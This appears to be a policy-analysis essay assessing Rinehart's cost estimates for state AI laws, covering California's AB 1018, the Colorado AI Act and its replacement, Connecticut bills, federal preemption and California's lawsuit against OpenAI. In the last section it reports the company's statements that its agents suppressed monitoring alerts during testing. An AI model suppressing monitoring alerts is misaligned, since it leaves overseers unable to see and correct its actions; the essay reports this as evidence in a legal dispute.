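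Rinehart argued that the RAISE Act's costs would be unpredictable because the models' estimates differed. The spread may come from the models rather than the law. For the much simpler federal reporting rule, the highest first-year estimate was four times the lowest, compared with less than three times for the RAISE Act. The RAISE Act estimates for later years differed more, by a factor of almost six.

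### What AB 1018 would have cost the government

The cost argument is stronger for automated-decision bills, because they apply to ordinary employers, landlords and hospitals. California's AB 1018, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, covered any system used to make or facilitate a consequential decision in areas including work, housing, credit, health care and insurance. Developers would have had to evaluate their systems every year and, from 2030, hire outside auditors. Deployers would have had to notify people before and after a decision, hear their appeals and let them correct wrong data.

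Rinehart (2025), in *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill*, began with the state agencies' own cost estimates. *Automated decision systems* (Office of Senate Floor Analyses, 2025) gives these in full. The State Controller expected to spend about $3.6 million over three years. UC Health, the University of California's hospital system, expected to spend $42 million upfront and then about $24 million a year. The courts' costs were unknown but "likely in the hundreds of millions annually," and the total for all state agencies might be similarly large.

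Some of these figures were conditional. The Controller's applied only if the office used systems that the bill covered. The courts feared that outside developers would withdraw the tools judges use to assess defendants before trial rather than comply. The corrections department expected no immediate cost because it did not think it used any covered systems, but it warned of a significant cost if its risk-assessment tools counted. The University of California and the courts' governing council opposed the bill, so they had a reason to estimate high.

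Still, UC Health's figure is better evidence for Rinehart's argument than any chatbot's estimate, because UC Health would have had to do the compliance work.

Rinehart also stressed the State Water Board's warning that the bill's definition might cover Excel workbooks. Lawmakers later excluded spreadsheets by name, as the August 2026 text in GovBuddy's *AB 1018* shows. He was right to complain that the bill would treat a restaurant's scheduling software much like a bank's loan screening, since even that later text lists work schedules among the employment decisions it covers.

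### From one firm to the whole economy

To estimate costs for private firms, Rinehart gave the bill's July 17 text to Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. This time he let each model choose the hourly wages as well as the number of hours. Gemini assumed $150 to $250 an hour, while Claude's blended rate was about $85 to $110. He noticed that Grok's listed wages did not produce the $70 and $65 used in its calculations (the mix it described averages $79.50). He published the transcripts with notes marking the models' errors.

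Estimates of the ten-year cost per firm ranged from $620,000, Gemini's figure for a deployer, to $8.3 million, Claude's figure for a developer. Most fell between $2 million and $6 million.

These totals are hard to reconcile with the yearly figures. The highest first-year cost was Claude's $132,000 for a developer, and Rinehart says the start of audits in 2030 would nearly double the annual burden. Even a developer that paid twice the first-year cost in all ten years would spend only $2.64 million. A total of $8.3 million would require the later years to cost about $1 million each. If the total is ten times too high, as in March, the correct figure is $830,000, or about $92,000 a year, which is consistent with the first-year cost. The same error probably affects the other estimates, which would put the usual cost per firm at $200,000 to $600,000 over ten years.

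To estimate the economy-wide total, Rinehart used the models to identify which industries the bill would affect, then matched those industries to state counts of businesses. He multiplied the number of businesses in each category by the ten-year cost per firm, combining developer and deployer costs for industries that faced both. Even when he assumed only 5 percent of businesses would have to comply, the total could reach trillions of dollars.

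The $1 trillion total is not usable. Reaching it at $6 million per firm would require about 167,000 firms to comply, three times as many as the privacy law covers. AB 1018 had no similar size limit, so it could have covered more firms, but a small shop using one purchased product would be unlikely to spend millions on notices and appeals. The industry categories were also very broad; Gemini listed all of manufacturing. Rinehart conceded that the total was "sure to be higher than actual impact" and said he did not want to dwell on it. But he included it in his summary and offered the estimates to policymakers as concrete reference points for debate.

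The bill was also changing as he wrote. His list of duties included audits of large deployers and a right to opt out of automated decisions, though Bauer-Kahan had agreed in July to remove both. On September 5, four days before his article appeared, the Senate narrowed the bill again, excluding many generative AI systems and shortening how long firms had to keep records.

### The case for the bill

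Rinehart's method counts only costs, so it can't show whether a bill's benefits outweigh them. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Automated decision systems* (2025) presents the benefits that supporters expected. The bill's sponsors, the Service Employees International Union and the advocacy group TechEquity Action, cited lending models that were twice as likely to reject Black applicants as white applicants with the same finances. They also cited a health-care system that underestimated how much care Black patients needed. The committee added that Amazon had trained a hiring tool on ten years of résumés, mostly from men, and that the tool rated women lower as a result.

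Such discrimination is often already illegal, as Rinehart usually points out. Supporters of AB 1018 argued that people can't use their legal rights if they don't know that software helped to reject them. The bill would have required that they be told, and testing before release might have found the bias before it harmed anyone. This is a good argument for notices and tests, but it doesn't show how much firms should spend on them.

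Lenders had the best specific objection. Federal law already required them to explain why they had refused someone credit and to offer a way to dispute the information behind the refusal. They said that appeals to a human underwriter would revive a process the mortgage industry had barely used for nearly thirty years. Bauer-Kahan agreed to exempt financial firms from the developer's duties for their lending systems, but not from the notice and appeal requirements. The exemption weakens Rinehart's example of a community bank that gives up automated credit scoring to avoid spending $3 million on compliance, especially because using a consumer credit score did not by itself trigger the bill's duties.

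He wrote, too, that the bill "effectively criminalizes mathematical efficiency." Its penalties were civil, up to $25,000 per violation.

### How AB 1018 ended

The Assembly passed AB 1018 50 to 16 in June 2025. On September 12, three days after Rinehart's article, Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan postponed the bill until 2026. According to her office's *1018 Legislative Update* (2025), the delay was to allow more talks with opponents and the governor's office. LAist counted more than 70 opponents.

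The bill was much smaller when it returned in August 2026. The Orange County Business Council, which opposed it, lists the changes in *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated after spending the 2025 session* (2026). Developers no longer had to carry out impact assessments or hire auditors, and mainly had to give deployers instructions and technical information. Deployers had to offer most explanations and appeals only to people who had received an adverse outcome, such as a rejection, and had 30 days instead of five to notify them.

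These changes removed much of the developers' work whose cost Rinehart's models had estimated. Opponents still objected to the remaining work. In its *Floor Alert*, the technology trade association CCIA concedes that the amendments reduced some costs but lists others that remained, including those of identifying covered systems, training staff and setting up an appeals process.

AB 1018 never reached Governor Newsom. The last action recorded in CalMatters' *AB 1018* is from August 30, when the Senate readied the bill for a final vote. *Late-Night Votes and Last-Minute Deals* (Sankus, 2026) reported that the legislature finished its two-year session on September 1. The bill died because there was no Senate vote on record by then.

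On September 30 Newsom signed a narrower bill, SB 947, according to Johnson (2026) in *On AI, Newsom gives labor only some of what it demanded*. It forbids employers to discipline or fire someone based on software alone. Tobey and colleagues explain that an employer relying *primarily* on software must have a person corroborate the result, tell the worker afterwards and, if asked, describe the data used. Business groups disliked this bill too. In *2026 Cost Drivers* (2026), CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, objects to "impractical requirements on employers of every size."

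### Whether AI will make compliance cheaper

Rinehart's ten-year totals assume that people will still do the compliance work a decade from now and that it will take them about as long. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a 2026 paper from LawAI, argues that AI systems will take over much of this work. They could run tests, write transparency reports, watch for incidents, train employees and correspond with regulators. The paper's two authors say they are generally on opposite sides of the debate over AI regulation. They accept that compliance can be very expensive, citing California's estimate of about $55 billion for initial compliance with its original privacy law.

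This matters most for the later years, where the models' estimates exceeded the official ones by the widest margin. At the top of Claude's and Grok's range, a risk assessment takes 240 hours in each later year, or 2,160 hours over nine years. If AI cut the hours by a fifth each year after the first of the nine, the total would fall to about 1,040. Nobody knows the real rate, but any steady decline would reduce a ten-year estimate considerably.

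The paper warns lawmakers against imposing expensive rules in the hope that technology will later lower the cost of complying. It proposes "automatability triggers," under which a rule would take effect only once AI had brought that cost below a set level. This would address much of Rinehart's objection about cost, particularly for small firms, if someone could measure the cost reliably. The range of answers he got from four chatbots suggests that doing so would be difficult.

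Some costs would remain however good AI becomes, because it can't shorten a compulsory waiting period or supply a human judgment that the law requires. For example, a California employer that relies mainly on software to fire someone will still have to pay a person to check the decision.

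## The Colorado AI Act, discrimination bills and the call for federal preemption

California's legislature did not pass AB 1018, but Colorado had enacted a similar law two years earlier. Governor Jared Polis signed SB 24-205, the Colorado AI Act, on May 17, 2024. When Rinehart testified to Congress in November 2025, the act was his main example of a state AI law gone wrong.

### What the Act required

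The Act applied to "high-risk" systems, meaning those that made a consequential decision about someone or were a substantial factor in one. It covered decisions about education, jobs, loans, government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services. Developers and deployers had to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, including unequal effects that nobody intended. According to the National Association of Attorneys General, no state had imposed such a duty before.

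A developer had to tell its customers the system's purpose, how it was trained and tested, and its known risks of discrimination. A deployer had to run a risk-management program, complete a yearly impact assessment for each system, and notify people before using the system to make a decision about them. Anyone who received an adverse decision could ask for an explanation, correct wrong data and appeal to a human. Small deployers were exempt from some of these duties.

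Only the attorney general could enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. A company that carried out the listed duties gained a "rebuttable presumption" that it had used reasonable care, so a court would assume it had unless someone showed otherwise. This partly answers Rinehart's objection to SB 1047 that a company can't know in advance how much care is enough. It proved harder to determine which systems the Colorado Act covered.

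### The costs in Rinehart's testimony

Rinehart told the Joint Economic Committee that Colorado first expected to implement its AI Act within existing budgets, but that its estimate rose to "nearly $650,000 per year just before passage." The fiscal notes show no such rise. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *Fiscal Note* (2024), from April, and *Revised Fiscal Note* (2024), from May 4, both say the bill required no appropriation, and the revised note does not mention $650,000.

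The figure comes from Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *Final Fiscal Note* (2024), published in August, three months after Polis signed the bill. It was the Judicial Department's estimate for 2025–26, mostly for probation work, and the department assumed that the Act covered any work a computer completed without a human. Legislative staff read the Act more narrowly and again concluded that no appropriation was required.

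The projected cost did later rise. According to the law firm Taft's *Colorado Gives Businesses Breathing Room Before AI Act Takes Effect*, the state's budget director, Mark Ferrandino, put it at $2.5 million to $5 million a year in August 2025, and Polis suggested as much as $6 million. Denver7's *Colorado's AI regulations will be under the microscope during special legislative session* reported that the Judicial Department had doubled its own estimate to at least $1.4 million. Representative Brianna Titone, one of the Act's sponsors, said of the new total, "I just don't get it."

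Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 25B-004 Fiscal Note* (2025) gives a plausible reason. Since 2024, software companies had built generative AI into ordinary office products, and state agencies disagreed about which of these products the Act covered. The higher estimates did not fully persuade lawmakers, who gave the Judicial Department half a position when it had asked for seven. Polis also wanted the Act changed, which gave his office a reason to emphasize the cost.

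These figures are all costs to government. State agencies would have been deployers under the Act because they use AI to make decisions. A large employer would probably have had the same trouble working out which of its systems counted. But the totals can't be converted into a cost per firm, because the estimates don't include the number of systems they cover.

Connecticut's figure is even less useful for that purpose. The state's 2025 bill, SB 2, would have imposed the same duty of reasonable care as Colorado's law, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis* (2025). Rinehart said that complying with it would probably cost $3 million or more in the budget year. The amounts in the Connecticut Office of Fiscal Analysis' *OFA Fiscal Note* (2025) add up to between $2.8 million and $3.5 million, but only about $674,000 of that was for enforcement by the attorney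 general, including benefits for seven new employees. At least $1 million was for a computer model to simulate the effects of public policies, and $500,000 was for AI courses at a state college. Another $106,000 was for a regulatory sandbox, which lets companies test products under relaxed rules, an approach Rinehart recommended in the same testimony.

A later *OFA Fiscal Note* (2025) from the Connecticut Office of Fiscal Analysis shows that Senate amendments had cut the attorney general's costs to at most $309,000 by May 2025. The bill got no further than the House calendar, according to the bill tracker BillTrack50.

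For private firms, the testimony offered only Rinehart's estimates from language models, including the AB 1018 figure, which is probably ten times too high. He suggested that Congress build similar models, starting with a pilot project at the Congressional Budget Office.

Rinehart also argued that slower adoption does harm, because AI helps the least skilled workers most. He cited a study of 5,179 customer-support agents in which an AI assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 14 percent on average and by about 34 percent among novices. He acknowledged a trial in which AI slowed 16 experienced programmers by 19 percent. But none of the studies he described compares states with strict and light AI laws. Most of them tested tools that help people write, program or answer customers. The Colorado Act would rarely have covered such tools, because they don't decide who gets a job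 or a loan.

### Whether existing law is enough

Rinehart's main argument against laws like Colorado's is that discrimination is already illegal, whether a manager or a computer program does it. He quoted Daniel O'Keefe, the head of Connecticut's economic development department, who warned that an untested framework might help "discriminatory activity that is already illegal to evade best efforts at enforcement."

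Colorado's rebuttable presumption is a good example of how that might happen, which the passage Rinehart quoted does not explain. A company could complete all the paperwork, still discriminate, and start its defense with an advantage. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that supported the Act, made the same criticism and asked Colorado to remove the presumption. O'Keefe's concern was therefore reasonable, but lawmakers could have addressed it by deleting that one provision.

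One federal case shows that existing law can apply to an algorithm without an AI statute. In June 2022 the government sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act, according to *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review. Meta's software had disproportionately shown housing ads for mostly Black areas to Black users and ads for mostly white areas to white users. Meta quickly agreed to add a second system that rebalances who sees the ads.

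But a Facebook user couldn't see the ads that the software showed to someone else, so would have had little reason to suspect discrimination. The Act's supporters, like those of AB 1018, replied that people need notices before they can challenge such decisions. EFF added that impact assessments make companies look for problems before a victim comes forward. It also wanted people to be able to sue for themselves, because an attorney general will never have the staff to pursue every violation.

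The Harvard chapter identifies gaps in antidiscrimination law. The Constitution's Equal Protection Clause restrains only government, and courts generally require proof of intent to discriminate, which is hard to find when many people helped build the software. Title VII, the federal law on employment discrimination, also covers "disparate impact," meaning unequal effects even if nobody intended them. An employer can defend a practice that has a disparate impact by showing that it is job-related and necessary to the business, but the worker can still win if the employer refused a less discriminatory alternative. An employer can readily defend a model trained to predict job performance, and a worker who knows nothing about the model will struggle to propose an alternative.

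The chapter surveys 75 bills introduced between January 2022 and September 2024, 62 of them in the states, and sorts their provisions into four methods legislators have used to try to fill these gaps.

| Method | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ban a use | Colorado bill to stop landlords setting rents by algorithm | Blocks useful systems along with harmful ones |
| Regulate the process | New Jersey bill letting employees contest automated decisions | Helps individuals but can leave a biased system in place |
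| Restrict the data | Illinois bill against considering race in hiring and credit systems | Other data, such as zip codes, can stand in for race |
| Test the results | The Colorado AI Act's yearly impact assessments | Courts may find it unconstitutional |

The most common method was to test results. The constitutional doubt about this method comes from *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 Supreme Court case. A city had thrown out a firefighter promotion exam because the results differed sharply by race, and the Court ruled for the mostly white firefighters who sued. If changing a result to avoid a racial disparity can itself be discrimination, a law that requires companies to find and correct disparities may be open to the same challenge.

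### How Colorado replaced the Act

Polis had doubts about the Act from the start, especially about its coverage of unintended effects. A year later, Attorney General Phil Weiser, who would have to enforce the Act, asked lawmakers to fix it or delay it by a year so that he would not have to implement "a problematic law" (Weiser, 2025, *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318*). Lawmakers failed to agree on a fix that spring, but in a special session in August they moved the starting date from February 1 to June 30, 2026 (The Colorado Sun, 2025).

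In April 2026 Musk's xAI sued to block the Act. The federal government moved to join the case on April 24, its first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The Justice Department argued that Colorado was violating the Equal Protection Clause by requiring companies to prevent unintentional disparities while exempting some discrimination meant to advance diversity.

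The Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group that supported the Act, had already responded in 2024 that rules against discriminatory impact were a central part of civil rights law. The Justice Department's reasoning creates a difficulty for Rinehart's position because it could also weaken Title VII's rules on disparate impact, which are among the existing laws most likely to apply to a biased algorithm.

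No court settled the question before the Act was due to take effect. Cole reported in *Trump's DOJ joins xAI suit against Colorado AI law* that Weiser agreed with xAI to suspend enforcement. On April 27 the federal court ordered him not to enforce the Act, or any law amending it, until he had finished writing rules and the court had ruled in the case.

Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14, 2026. According to CAID's *State Spotlight* (2026), it grew out of a proposal backed unanimously in March by his working group, which included consumer advocates, hospitals and large technology companies. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains that the new law removes the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. This was the 2024 Act's central duty, and it never took effect.

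The replacement law covers technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 26-189 Fiscal Note* (2026) describes the duties as they stood a week before the signing. Developers must give deployers instructions and information about training data and known risks. Deployers must notify people beforehand and, within 30 days of an adverse outcome, explain the software's role and how to request a human review. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking action. The law also voids contract terms that make someone else pay for a company's own discriminatory use of the technology, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

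In the Harvard chapter's terms, Colorado still regulates process but has stopped requiring companies to test results. A rejected applicant can ask a person to review the decision, but the company no longer has to check each year whether its system rejects one group more often than another. That is a loss for anyone who accepts EFF's argument for early detection. The change also brings the law closer to what Rinehart wanted, because discrimination law remains the main protection and the new duties mostly help people use it.

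The extra cost to the state in the fiscal note is $56,286, for a single year of rule-writing. This figure is not comparable with the earlier $2.5 million to $5 million, because staff assumed that agencies' budgets already included the money to start complying with the 2024 Act.

Colorado's replacement statute takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's case delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Connecticut made a similar retreat. According to Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026), its SB 5, signed on May 29, 2026, requires disclosure when employers use AI in employment decisions but does not require risk assessments or address algorithmic discrimination.

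### Narrow preemption and its fortunes

Rinehart wants a "narrowly tailored" preemption law that would not create a large new regulator. He would add safe harbors, pilot programs and sandboxes in which firms could test uses of AI that legal rules now obstruct, such as drafting contracts. He did not say which state laws the preemption law should override or whether Congress should replace them with federal duties.

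Before he testified, the Senate had rejected a much broader version, a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation that Polis had supported. It voted 99 to 1 on July 1, 2025 to remove the moratorium from a budget bill.

President Trump then turned to the courts. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to create an AI Litigation Task Force, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026). An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the task force has to win its challenges in court. The order also told the Commerce Department to evaluate state AI laws, but the department had not published its evaluation when the law firm wrote in the spring.

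Preemption returned to Congress in June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Eleven AI bills passed House committees that summer, but Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September.

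By December the leading proposals had moved away from Rinehart's remedy. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, described three in *The strongest AI bills yet*: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. None has become law, and they would at most set a national minimum. States could still keep or add stronger laws, which Rinehart wants Congress to prevent.

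The simplest argument for state action is that Congress has not passed its own AI law. If it overrode state AI laws without replacing them, people would have only the general laws whose gaps the states were trying to fill. In the Connecticut Governor's Office's *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections* (2026), the state's attorney general, William Tong, welcomed SB 5 by saying that Connecticut was "done waiting for the tech elites and Washington."

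Colorado's experience supports both sides of the preemption debate. The state passed a law that its own governor and attorney general considered flawed, and companies faced two years of uncertainty over duties that never applied. But Colorado also corrected the mistake before the law took effect, without help from Congress. A similar mistake in a federal law would have affected the whole country. Now that Colorado and Connecticut have both settled on disclosure, a national employer may be able to meet much of both laws with one set of notices, which weakens the complaint about a patchwork of state laws.

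### California's suit against OpenAI

A recent lawsuit tests existing law on frontier models, the subject of the other family of bills. On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* invokes two general state laws, one on unfair competition and one on public nuisance. Neither was written for AI, but the unfair competition law bans any unlawful business practice, so a claim under it can be based on a violation of another statute.

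California alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous, and that it misled the public about its safeguards. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a court to order the company to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that the state is singling it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified.

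The suit is good evidence for Rinehart's claim that there is no legal vacuum. Four months after the break-in, and two years after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the state found grounds to seek many of the remedies that bill would have allowed, including an injunction and penalties. But a court has yet to decide whether careless testing of an AI model is a public nuisance.

The case also depends on information that OpenAI might not have released. Bonta cited the company's reports that its agents had suppressed monitoring alerts and that more capable models are harder to supervise. He would have had less evidence against a more secretive company, which is a reason to require incident reports even if existing law can punish the conduct.

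The suit also shows how narrow Rinehart's preemption would have to be. Much of the existing law he relies on is state law, including most liability for injuries and much of consumer protection, and in this case a state official is using it to change how a company develops AI. A federal law that barred states from regulating AI development in any form could block this suit along with the statutes Rinehart opposes.
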